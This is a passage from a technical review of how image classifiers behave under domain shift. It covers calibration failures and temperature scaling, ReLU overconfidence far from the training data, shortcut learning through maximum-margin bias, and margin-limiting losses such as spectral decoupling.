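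This advantage did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained ResNet, Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical datasets, which ranged in size from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans and included chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The two convolutional networks were the best calibrated on all four. The researchers then applied 15 kinds of artificial damage to the skin images, the only medical set they tested under shift. ECE rose along with the error rate in all four architectures. They conclude that the newer networks were robust on ImageNet because of how they were trained, particularly their pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, and not because of their architectures.

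The largest recent test covers satellite and aerial images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and kept their weights fixed. On top of each they trained a linear softmax classifier, using four datasets in turn. On clean images, calibration was good, with an average ECE between 0.03 and 0.04. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur:

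| Condition | Average accuracy, severity 3 | Average accuracy, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Accuracy on clean images was 0.84. Almost every classifier became overconfident, and more so as the damage increased. At severity 5, clouds cover the whole image, so it is reasonable for a classifier to get most answers wrong. Its confidence should then have fallen to about 0.15, but the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Most of the wrong answers had high confidence, so a rule that refers low-confidence images to a human would have caught few of them.

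Lehmann and colleagues also dispute a 2021 finding by Minderer and colleagues that the model families best calibrated on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on shifted versions of it. That finding suggested that testing on familiar data would be a fair guide to performance elsewhere. In the satellite experiments, the ranking by clean ECE barely predicted the ranking under clouds. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 at severity 3. This figure is imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but the agreement also faded with severity under noise and blur. The two findings may be compatible. The satellite classifiers were so similarly calibrated on clean images that their order there may have been largely accidental, whereas the 2021 families differed more.

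### Why confidence can stay high far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of networks gives high confidence to almost all inputs that are far enough from the training data, where one might expect low confidence.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

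z(x) = Vx + a

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outward along a straight line. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so the line can't re-enter a region once it has left. Beyond some value of α, it must stay in a single region for good. The difference between the logits of classes k and j is then

z_k − z_j = α (v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

where v_k and v_j are rows of V. If no two rows are identical, the first term is nonzero for almost every x and grows in proportion to α. One class pulls ahead of all the others, and its probability tends to 1. Dividing the logits by a temperature only means that α has to be larger before the same thing happens.

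The proof doesn't use the training loss and applies equally to a network with random weights, so this kind of overconfidence comes from the architecture combined with the softmax rather than from cross-entropy. Hein and colleagues contrast this with a radial basis function network, in which each training example contributes less to the logits the farther the input is from it. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero and the probabilities approach 1/K for each of K classes, even though this network is also trained with cross-entropy.

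The theorem implies very little about ordinary photographs. Pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so a picture whose brightest pixel is 0.5 can at most be doubled. Hein and colleagues note that their result does not directly apply to images. A photographed truck differs from a rendered one in texture, lighting and background, and isn't a scaled-up version of anything in the training set. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, because their logits aren't piecewise linear functions of the input. It does rule out a general guarantee that confidence will fall with distance from the training data.

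Lehmann and colleagues offer an explanation closer to real images. They compared each encoder's features for clean and damaged versions of the same pictures, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the overall arrangement of the images in feature space is unchanged. Similarity averaged about 0.82 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. But the satellite encoders lost just as much of the information needed for the task. If damage removes that information but barely changes the features, the classifier receives nearly the same input and returns nearly the same confidence.

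The confident errors are consistent with this explanation. Lehmann and colleagues counted the test images whose features moved more than the median distance and that the classifier misclassified with confidence above 0.9. These made up about 14% of the images for the satellite encoders and 6% for the others. The evidence is a correlation across 15 encoders that differ in many other ways, and they present the explanation as a hypothesis.

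### Why a temperature fitted on the source fails

A temperature fitted on source examples matches confidence to source accuracy, which usually overstates accuracy on the target.

Two hypothetical networks each sort images into two classes. For every image, the first network's logit for its chosen class is 4 higher than its logit for the other class, and the second network's is 1.5 higher. Both networks are right on 90% of source images and 70% of target images.

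| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before scaling | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Temperature fitted on the source | 1.82 | 0.68 |
| Confidence after scaling | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ECE on the target before scaling | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| ECE on the target after scaling | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Temperature scaling fitted on the source reduces the first network's overconfidence on the target but doesn't eliminate it. It makes the second network's calibration on the target worse. That network was underconfident on the source, and its low confidence partly offset its loss of accuracy on the target. Scaling raises its confidence and removes this offset.

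Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet images and applied them to the shifted sets, which improved calibration for some networks and worsened it for others. ResNet and Vision Transformer, which had been overconfident, became better calibrated on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. ConvNeXt's calibration improved on ImageNet-V2 but worsened on ImageNet-A. EVA's calibration worsened on both, and on ImageNet-C temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. Three recalibration methods more elaborate than temperature scaling also worsened EVA's calibration at these severities. The newer networks still had lower ECE after recalibration than the older ones.

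Even a mild shift can cause problems when the temperature is fitted on source data. Asare's networks were 98% to 99% accurate on the validation scans but about 95% accurate on the test scans, which came from a different mix of hospitals and collections. Fitting the temperature on the validation scans reduced the test ECE in eight of nine training runs, but the cross-entropy on the test scans rose in all nine, in one case from 0.228 to 0.262. The sharper probabilities brought average confidence closer to accuracy but increased the loss on confident mistakes, which ECE alone would not have shown.

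A temperature fitted on source data may not help at all when images are heavily damaged. Lehmann and colleagues fitted theirs on 400 clean images per dataset and found that scaling could not correct the loss of calibration under shift. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the model's confidence was nearly the same for every image, so no single temperature could have suited both clean and severely darkened ones. A temperature of 0.50 cut the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it on the darkened images from 0.650 to 0.756.

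### Calibrating without target labels

Labelled target examples would solve the problem, but unsupervised domain adaptation has none. Adaptation also tends to make the problem worse. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) compared adaptation methods on 12 transfer tasks from Office-Home, a collection of artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs of the same everyday objects. Methods with higher target accuracy also had higher ECE.

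Their remedy, TransCal, still uses the labelled source examples but gives more weight to those that look like target examples. If p(x) is the probability of an input in the source and q(x) its probability in the target, then for any measure of error L,

average of L over the target = average of w(x) × L over the source, where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

Practitioners train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and estimate w(x) from its output. TransCal raises these weights to a power between 0 and 1, chosen during fitting, so that a few very large ones don't dominate. The equation holds only if a given input has the same label probabilities in both domains and the source contains some examples of everything found in the target. If no rendering looks much like a photograph, the source has no suitable examples to weight more heavily.

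Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, argue that weighting source images by their resemblance to the target does not address the main difficulty, which is the drop in accuracy on the target. In one Office-Home task, they grouped the source images by this resemblance and found about the same accuracy in every group, well above the accuracy on the target. Reweighting the source images therefore could not reproduce the drop.

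Their own method works directly on the target images. Confidence can be computed there without labels, and fitting a temperature requires only the accuracy within groups of similar confidence, not knowledge of which individual answers are right. To estimate each group's accuracy on the target, they estimate the overall target accuracy, divide it by the source accuracy, and multiply the group's source accuracy by that ratio. For example, if accuracy is 90% on the source and an estimated 60% on the target, the ratio is two thirds, and a group with 96% accuracy on the source has an estimated accuracy of 64% on the target. They then choose the temperature that brings the confidence of the target groups closest to these estimates.

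To estimate target accuracy, Penso and Goldberger mostly used a method that makes 50 altered copies of the labelled source data, for instance by cropping or blurring the images. It measures how far each copy is from the original and how much accuracy falls. A straight line fitted to these results predicts target accuracy from the target's distance to the source. On average, the prediction was off by 3.3 percentage points on Office-Home and 5.0 on VisDA (renderings to photographs).

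The table gives the calibration error in percent, measured with groups of equal size and averaged over three adaptation methods.

| Calibration | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 31.6 |
| Temperature fitted on the source | 15.3 | 22.9 |
| TransCal | 25.7 | 38.7 |
| Temperature fitted with estimated target accuracy | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Temperature fitted with true target labels | 3.5 | 2.0 |

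For one adaptation method on Office-Home, the average temperature was 1.87 when Penso and Goldberger fitted it on the source, 2.50 with estimated target accuracy and 2.86 with true target labels. The source-fitted temperature was much too low, so it corrected only some of the overconfidence.

TransCal's poor results conflict with the original paper, which reports that it improves calibration. Penso and Goldberger ran the published code and followed the original set-up, but they were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Their method sometimes fails too. It raised the calibration error from 15.9% to 18.6% when adapting from product pictures to photographs with one of the three adaptation methods. Even with the exact target accuracy, the error on that task was 12.6%, compared with 1.2% with true labels, which suggests that the assumption of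 a constant ratio across groups can be badly wrong.

The accuracy estimate is another weak point. One of the tested alternatives counts how many target images exceed a confidence threshold chosen on the source, so it relies on confidence, which shift distorts. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which such confidence-based estimates deteriorated under natural shift. Estimates based on altered copies of the source avoid this problem, but they depend on cropping and blurring being a reasonable guide to the real change. All of these experiments were also closed-set, and an unknown class has no source accuracy to rescale.

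### How much of this the loss explains

The first step in the argument, that minimising cross-entropy leads to overconfidence, holds on the source domain only for some training recipes. Others give good calibration or underconfidence. Confidence rises relative to accuracy under shift more generally, and one of the satellite results suggests that this rise doesn't depend on overconfidence at the source.

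One of the 16 encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested was untrained and computed random features. They trained only the linear classifier on top, with a penalty on large weights. On clean images it was less accurate than the rest, at 0.74, but about as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.039. Under the heaviest clouds its ECE reached 0.82, the highest of all. A model can therefore be extremely overconfident on changed images without being a deep network that has memorised its training set, and without using features learned from the source.

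None of these studies varied only the loss and then compared confidence under shift, so it is unknown whether another loss would have prevented this. The closest test replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that averages over many possible classifiers. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Overconfidence on the target is therefore weak evidence about what cross-entropy did during training, unless we also know how confident the same network was on new images from the source domain.

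## Why the loss can favour features of the source domain

Overconfidence on target images doesn't show whether a network relies on stable features or shortcut features. A stable feature, such as the shape of a truck, is linked to the label in the same way in every domain. A shortcut feature is linked to the label only in some domains, as tarmac is when most trucks in the training images stand on it. A network that relies on the shortcut does well on the source domain and badly on domains where the link doesn't hold.

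A shortcut can help even a perfectly trained model when the stable feature leaves some labels uncertain. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied perception tasks, such as telling hair colour from a photograph, where the stable feature determines the label and the shortcut adds no information. A model could bring its loss to zero with the stable feature alone, yet networks trained with cross-entropy still pick up shortcuts. They propose that this happens because cross-entropy training favours a maximum margin, to which it converges on separable data.

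### A linear task with a perfect feature

Their main example is small enough to analyse exactly. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. The input consists of d numbers:

x = (B·z, y, δ)

The first number is the shortcut multiplied by a scale B, the second is the label itself, and the remaining d − 2 are noise from a standard normal distribution. A linear classifier has a weight w_z for the shortcut, a weight w_y for the stable feature and a vector of weights w_e for the noise. It predicts the sign of

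w·x = B·w_z·z + w_y·y + w_e·δ

Setting w_y = 1 and every other weight to zero classifies all examples correctly, whatever the value of ρ.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with d = 300, B = 10 and ρ = 0.9, then tested it on 1,000 examples with ρ = 0.1. A classifier that used only the shortcut would get about 10% of the test examples right, and guessing would get 50%. The trained classifier got all of the training examples right but under 40% of the test examples. Its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes over the data, when the training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so underfitting does not explain the result.

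The classifier was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, but on only about 30% of the exceptions, where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Exceptions make up 90% of the test set, so overall accuracy was about 36%. The classifier got all of the roughly 100 exceptions in the training set right because it had memorised their noise.

### Why a shortcut can need smaller weights

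The maximum-margin solution is the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin, y(w·x), of at least 1, so it uses the shortcut if that allows a shorter w.

A classifier that uses only the stable feature needs w_y = 1 to reach a margin of 1, so its squared length is 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 gives the same margin wherever the shortcut is right and adds only 0.01 to the squared length. But the exceptions then have a margin of −1, and the noise weights have to raise the margin of each by 2.

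This adds little to the squared length of the weights when there are many noise dimensions. The squares of the 298 noise values in one example sum to about 298, and the noise vectors of two different examples are nearly perpendicular. Adding 2/298 of an exception's noise vector, multiplied by its label, to the weights therefore raises that exception's margin by about 2 and hardly affects the others. Each addition increases the squared length by 4/298, or about 0.013. With 10 exceptions, the total squared length is 0.01 + 0.134, or about 0.14, compared with 1 for the stable feature.

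This rough estimate ignores chance overlap between noise vectors. With 10 exceptions, the memorised noise typically moves the margins of the other examples up or down by about 0.4. Some margins would fall below 1, and the weights must grow to restore them, so the true figure is higher than 0.14.

Theorem 1 makes the comparison rigorous. Let n be the number of training examples and k the number of exceptions. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that if

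n > N₀, 0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

B·w_z > w_y

The maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if exceptions are rare, the shortcut is large enough and the noise has enough dimensions.

The proof divides the possible classifiers into those that favour the shortcut (B·w_z > w_y) and those that don't. In the first group, it constructs the classifier from the rough sum, with an allowance for overlap. For the second group, it finds a lower limit on length using convex duality, a standard method for finding such limits in minimisation problems. Under the theorem's conditions, the constructed classifier is shorter than this limit, so the shortest classifier overall must favour the shortcut. The construction works because the memorised noise raises the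 exceptions' margins in proportion to d but disturbs the other margins only in proportion to √d.

Memorised noise does not help on new data, because each new example has its own noise. The margin of a new exception is therefore centred on w_y − B·w_z, which is negative, so accuracy on exceptions is at most 50%. The result also holds for some datasets with more examples than dimensions, although earlier researchers had often attributed the problem to an excess of parameters. It does depend on the noise dimensions. Puli and colleagues point out that Ahuja and colleagues analysed a similar task without them in 2021 and concluded that cross-entropy training learns only the stable feature.

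### A gap between the theorem and the experiment

The experiment had about 100 exceptions instead of 10, so the rough sum is 1.35, more than for the stable solution. A mixture of the two solutions is shorter than either. Ignoring overlap, the best mixture has a squared length of about 0.57, with the stable feature contributing 0.57 to the typical margin and the shortcut 0.43. Overlap means that memorisation adds more to the length, which shifts the balance further towards the stable feature. The maximum-margin classifier for this dataset therefore probably relies mostly on the stable feature. The trained classifier did not, since it got only 30% of new exceptions right.

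The theorem doesn't cover the experiment either. In its proof, C₁ is about 5.6 million, so with 1,000 examples even a single exception would require about 45 million dimensions. Such constants are usually much larger than necessary, but the experiment's 300 dimensions are far fewer than the proof requires.

Slow convergence is a likely reason for the difference. The weights approach the maximum-margin direction only at the rate 1/log t, a limitation that *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes for its theorem about shortcuts. The scale of 10 also gives the shortcut weight larger gradients, so the model learns the shortcut first. The experiment may therefore show an early preference that takes an extremely long time to disappear, while the theorem describes a preference that remains in the limit.

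The number of dimensions also matters in practice. When Puli and colleagues repeated the linear experiment with 200 dimensions, test accuracy was 100%, although the classifier still gave the shortcut some weight. They cite this result against a 2021 analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues, which identified geometric properties of datasets that make a maximum-margin classifier give a shortcut non-zero weight. Such a weight is harmless if the stable feature's contribution is larger than the shortcut's, so predicting failure on exceptions requires comparing the two contributions, as Theorem 1 does.

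### Why equal margins favour the stable feature

A classifier that relies on the shortcut has unequal margins during training, because the shortcut adds to the margins of ordinary examples and subtracts from those of exceptions. The stable feature can give every example the same margin, but cross-entropy does not require equal margins. Its loss falls towards zero as long as every margin keeps growing.

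Theorem 2 shows that in the linear task nothing else can. If there are more examples than dimensions, and a classifier gives every training example the same margin b, then with probability 1 it has w_y = b and every other weight is zero. To see why, write out the margin of one example:

w_y + B·w_z·(y·z) + y·(w_e·δ) = b

The product y·z is 1 for ordinary examples and −1 for exceptions. The noise term would have to equal b − w_y − B·w_z on every ordinary example and b − w_y + B·w_z on every exception. These are n equations in fewer than n weights, so with random noise the only solution sets the noise weights to zero. Both values must then be zero, which gives w_z = 0 and w_y = b.

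When there are more dimensions than examples, many classifiers have equal margins, and some of them use the shortcut. Theorem 2 therefore gives no guarantee for large networks, which have far more parameters than training examples. For these networks, the argument for equal margins rests on experiments.

### Four losses that limit the margin

Puli and colleagues tested four losses that fall until the margin m reaches a certain size, then rise as it grows further. In the table, L(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)) is the ordinary two-class cross-entropy, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function.

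| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| σ-damp | L(m × (1 − σ(m/T))) |
| σ-stitch | L(m) up to a threshold u, then L(2u − m) |
| marg-log | L(m) + λ log(1 + m²) |
| Spectral decoupling | L(m) + λm² |

The user chooses the constants T, u and λ. For example, spectral decoupling with λ = 0.1 gives the lowest loss at a margin of about 1.2, where the confidence is 0.77. Larger margins increase the loss even when the answer is right. These losses therefore even out the margins and also limit confidence during training, much as label smoothing and LogitNorm restrain the logits.

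On the linear task with 300 dimensions, the new losses brought test accuracy to 100% or close to it, most of them within 5,000 passes over the data. They also worked for a two-layer network trained on 3,000 examples with 100 dimensions. With plain cross-entropy, that network's test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 40,000 passes.

The larger tests used three datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the model has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background, which is either water or land. In CelebA, it has to classify celebrities as blond or not, and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, it has to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcuts are mentions of particular demographic groups. Each combination of label and shortcut forms a group, such as waterbirds on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group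 where the model does worst.

The comparison included two existing methods that train a model twice. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight in the second round to examples that the first model got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) uses the first model to infer the groups, then trains the second to give examples with the same label similar representations, even when they come from different groups. Each cell in the table gives two worst-group accuracies in percent. For the first, the researchers chose settings and stopping times using group labels on validation data. For the second, they used only the class labels.

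| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| CNC | 68.0 / 60.0 | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| marg-log | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

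All four losses beat cross-entropy on every dataset, whether tuned with or without group labels. On Waterbirds, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% with group labels, and from 69.1% to 78.7% without them. The advantage over JTT and CNC is clearest without group labels, which is the more realistic case because people often don't know what the shortcuts are. With group labels, JTT did as well as the best of the new losses on CivilComments.

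Each figure averages only two training runs. On CelebA, cross-entropy's standard deviation was 9.4 points, larger than the 6.6 points by which it trailed σ-damp. The new losses also had more settings to tune, including separate constants for each class, which were used because one class made up over 75% of each dataset. But four losses beat cross-entropy in all 24 comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck.

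### The gradient starvation account

Spectral decoupling is older than the margin explanation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Gradient Starvation* to address networks' failure to learn weaker features after learning strong ones. Once a network has learned a strong feature, the examples containing it have large margins and therefore small gradients. The weaker features in those examples then get too little gradient for the network to learn them.

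Pezeshki and colleagues formalise this for very wide networks, whose outputs are approximately linear in their weights. They split what the network can learn into perpendicular directions, which they call features, each with a strength s. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength when most training examples depend mainly on one and slightly on the other.

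Their remedy replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the logits. Let α_i be the size of the gradient on example i. Under the usual penalty, the equation for each α_i involves all the others. Under the new penalty it becomes

rate of change of α_i = η × (log((1 − α_i)/α_i) − α_i/λ)

where η is the learning rate. Each example now evolves independently, hence "decoupling". The equation is also the same for every example, so every α_i settles at the same value, and because α_i depends only on the margin, all the margins end up equal. In this setting, then, the starvation analysis leads to the same equal margins that Puli and colleagues recommend.

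In the Colored MNIST experiment, a network has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. The dataset's makers also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no method can exceed 75% accuracy by using shape. Test accuracy was 23.7% with plain cross-entropy, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% with ordinary training on grey images.

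The researchers also showed the trained networks coloured images without any digit. Both networks were right only 9.4% of the time, so spectral decoupling had not removed the colour shortcut. But the cross-entropy network's answers had an entropy of 0.00, meaning complete certainty, while those of the network trained with spectral decoupling had an entropy of 0.41. When a digit was present, its shape could therefore outweigh the colour in the less certain network. This is some of the most direct evidence that limiting confidence during training changes how a network uses a shortcut. However, the researchers tuned all methods on the test environment, so the result shows what the penalty can do under favourable settings.

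### What spectral decoupling changes

Puli and colleagues object that gradient starvation can't explain why the spectral decoupling penalty works on their linear task. The theorem about starvation assumes that any two training examples are nearly perpendicular. The linear task violates this assumption. Two examples with the same label and shortcut have an inner product made up of 100 from the shortcut, 1 from the stable feature and a random amount from the noise, and for about half of such pairs the total exceeds 101. Spectral decoupling still brings test accuracy on the task to 100%.

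They also reject simplicity bias as a sufficient explanation. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that a neural network can learn a linear pattern before a non-linear one, and others have attributed shortcuts to this tendency to learn simple patterns first. But in the linear task, the shortcut and the stable feature are equally simple in this sense. The tendency also doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the stable feature later.

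*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) defines simplicity differently, calling a feature simple if it accounts for much of the variance in the data. In the linear task, the shortcut varies between −10 and 10 and the stable feature between −1 and 1, so the shortcut is by far the simpler feature. The maximum-margin classifier prefers high-variance directions because they need smaller weights to produce a given output. Its preference for shortcuts is therefore a simplicity bias under this definition.

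Their remedy is whitening, which transforms the inputs so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. The shortcut then no longer benefits from its larger scale. For centred data, they show that maximising the margin after whitening is the same as minimising the sum of squared margins while keeping every margin at least 1. This discourages margins that are larger than necessary, so it favours equal margins without changing the loss.

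Holstege and colleagues also relate whitening to spectral decoupling. For a linear model on centred data, the sum of the squared logits is proportional to the squared length of the weights measured after whitening, so penalising the logits is the same as whitening the data and penalising the weights. An ordinary weight penalty is 0.01 for using the shortcut at full strength and 1 for using the stable feature. Spectral decoupling penalises both equally because they produce the same output.

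This explains the success on the linear task without relying on the starvation theorem. It also means the loss isn't solely responsible for the shortcut, since the same cross-entropy leads to a different classifier when the features have a different scale.

Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy in a close variant of the linear task, with slight noise in the stable feature, as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples. Holstege and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the features of fine-tuned networks, repeating the image experiments ten times. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points and also helped significantly on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another and the shortcut is a negation word. They suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance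 feature, in which case equalising the variances doesn't weaken them.

### When the stable feature varies

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the preference for a maximum margin can't be the only major cause, because shortcuts survive when a penalty controls the margins. They prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, a linear network's decision boundary converges to the one squared error would give. Squared error doesn't reward ever larger margins, but it still favours the shortcut in their model.

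In this model the examples form clusters around central points, with more examples in the clusters that fit the shortcut. When the centres are perpendicular and of length 1, a cluster containing a share π of the data gets a weight of size

π / (σ² + π)

where σ² is the variance within clusters. Suppose that one cluster holds 90% of the examples and another 10%. With a variance of 1, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the common cluster counts about five times as much. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, which are nearly equal.

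The two theorems are compatible. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the stable feature is always exactly 1 or −1, so it can give every example the same margin. In the cluster model, the stable feature varies between examples and no linear classifier can make all margins equal, so the best compromise favours whatever is common in the training data. Real images are closer to the cluster model in this respect, so limiting margins should reduce reliance on shortcuts but not eliminate it.

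Lim and colleagues also found that a pretrained ResNet-18 learned the shortcut more easily than the true label on both Waterbirds and CelebA. But they had identified each shortcut by inspecting which test images the trained network got wrong, so the finding that its predictions followed the shortcut is partly a result of how they chose the shortcut.

Newer work also points to causes other than the loss. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on images that paired a handwritten digit with a small photograph, either of which predicted the label. Networks with ordinary ReLU units relied on a shortcut, but changing the activation function could steer them towards either half of the image. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) argues that shortcuts do most harm when a network also memorises the exceptions, because the training loss then reaches zero before the network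 has learned anything better. This agrees with the noise mechanism in the linear task and with the idea that learning stops when gradients become small.

Depth may also affect whether a model keeps relying on a shortcut. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), one-layer models trained on data where a shortcut held at least 70% of the time stayed at 1–20% accuracy on examples that contradicted it, even after 15,000 passes over the data. Two-layer models often learned to generalise, with a best rate of 77%, so an early shortcut need not be permanent.

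### Sensitivity to training settings

The gain from the new losses depends heavily on how well the cross-entropy baseline is trained. Pezeshki and colleagues reported that spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. Puli and colleagues got a similar worst-group accuracy of 81.4% with spectral decoupling, but their cross-entropy baseline reached 72.8%. Their gain was therefore about 9 points rather than 43, and most of that difference comes from the stronger baseline.

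Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay on CelebA. With cross-entropy, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points and exceeded 60% for only two combinations. Each of the four new losses exceeded 70% for all eight, although the researchers used group labels to retune the loss's other settings for each combination.

They think a large learning rate and strong weight decay make training too unstable for the margins to grow far, which has an effect similar to limiting them directly. The best cross-entropy model, from the thirteenth pass over the data, fits this explanation. Its loss was about 0.4 on both ordinary examples and exceptions, whereas with a lower learning rate, the loss on exceptions was much higher. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links large learning rates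 to less reliance on shortcuts.

Weight decay alone is not a reliable remedy. On an 800-dimensional version of the linear task, a very weak penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, but stronger penalties reduced it below the level reached with no penalty. Limiting the size of the weights favours the shortcut, which needs less weight for the same output. On CelebA, strong weight decay was combined with a high learning rate, so their effects are hard to separate.

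CelebA also violates the assumption of a perfect stable feature. Puli and colleagues trained a model on groups of equal size, which removes the shortcut, and the model still reached only 89% accuracy on the worst group. Many of its apparent mistakes were mislabelled photographs, such as blond people labelled as not blond. The new losses still helped on CelebA, so they can work without the perfect labels that Theorems 1 and 2 assume.

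### From shortcuts to a change of domain

Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments change how often combinations seen in training occur. Some landbirds in the Waterbirds training set appear over water, and these exceptions show that the background is unreliable. When the domain changes, the training data may contain no such exceptions. In VisDA's renderings, for example, the outline of a particular 3D model of a truck always predicts "truck".

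The argument for equal margins fails if the shortcut has no exceptions, a case Theorem 2 excludes by requiring at least one. If the shortcut z always equals the label in the linear task, every classifier with w_y + B·w_z = b gives all examples the same margin b, whether it uses the stable feature or the shortcut. The maximum-margin classifier then has no noise to memorise, and with B = 10 it gets 99% of its margin from the shortcut. Limiting the margin doesn't help identify which feature will hold in the target domain, because nothing in the source distinguishes the two.

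Real domains may also differ in several shortcuts at once. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) criticises the field for assuming that each dataset has a single shortcut, and gives Waterbirds as the main example. *Peel, Don't Whack* proves for a simple linear model that after a method has dealt with only some of the shortcuts, a maximum-margin classifier can misclassify every example in which all the remaining shortcuts are reversed.

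Yang and colleagues (2023) tested five existing methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts under an actual change of domain in *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift*. Their models classified four diseases from chest X-rays, and the suspected shortcut was patients' demographic characteristics. The methods could reduce the gaps between demographic groups on the original dataset, but this improvement often did not carry over to images from five other hospitals.

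## Class-level bias on target data

When a network's features work badly on target data, its errors may be spread unevenly across the classes. If the target data contains only known classes, the network can assign many photographs from other classes to some of them. If the data also contains unknown classes, the network can give many photographs from those classes the same known label.

### Confusion between known classes

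In *Minimum Class Confusion for Versatile Domain Adaptation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network on VisDA's renderings and tabulated the labels it gave to photographs of each class. It labeled more than 25% of the real cars as trucks. They found the same kind of confusion between similar classes in other adaptation settings.

This shows where the errors on cars went, but not that the network overused the label "truck". A comparable network in the same paper, also trained only on renderings, classified 8.5% of real trucks correctly. Given 100 cars and 100 trucks, a network with both rates would label a little over 25 of the cars and 8 or 9 of the trucks "truck", about 34 images in all. Unless it also gave that label to many photographs from the other ten classes, it would predict "truck" less often than trucks appeared. Two classes can therefore be badly confused whether one,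 both or neither of them is predicted too often.

### The class-confusion loss

The remedy that Jin and colleagues propose measures confusion without target labels, from the probabilities alone. If a network gives a photograph 0.5 for "car" and 0.5 for "truck", the product of the two is 0.25. If it gives 0.99 and 0.01, the product is 0.0099. Their loss adds up such products over a batch of target images in four steps:

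1. Divide the logits by a temperature, because overconfident probabilities hide the confusion.
2. Give each image i a weight w_i proportional to 1 + exp(−H_i), where H_i is the entropy of its prediction, and scale the weights to average 1. A completely certain prediction gets at most twice the weight of a completely uncertain one.
3. For each pair of classes j and k, compute C_jk = Σ_i w_i p_ij p_ik.
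4. Divide each C_jk by the sum of its row, so that every class counts equally however often it appears in the batch.

The loss is the sum of all entries with j ≠ k, divided by the number of classes K. Training minimises this loss on the target images together with ordinary cross-entropy on the source.

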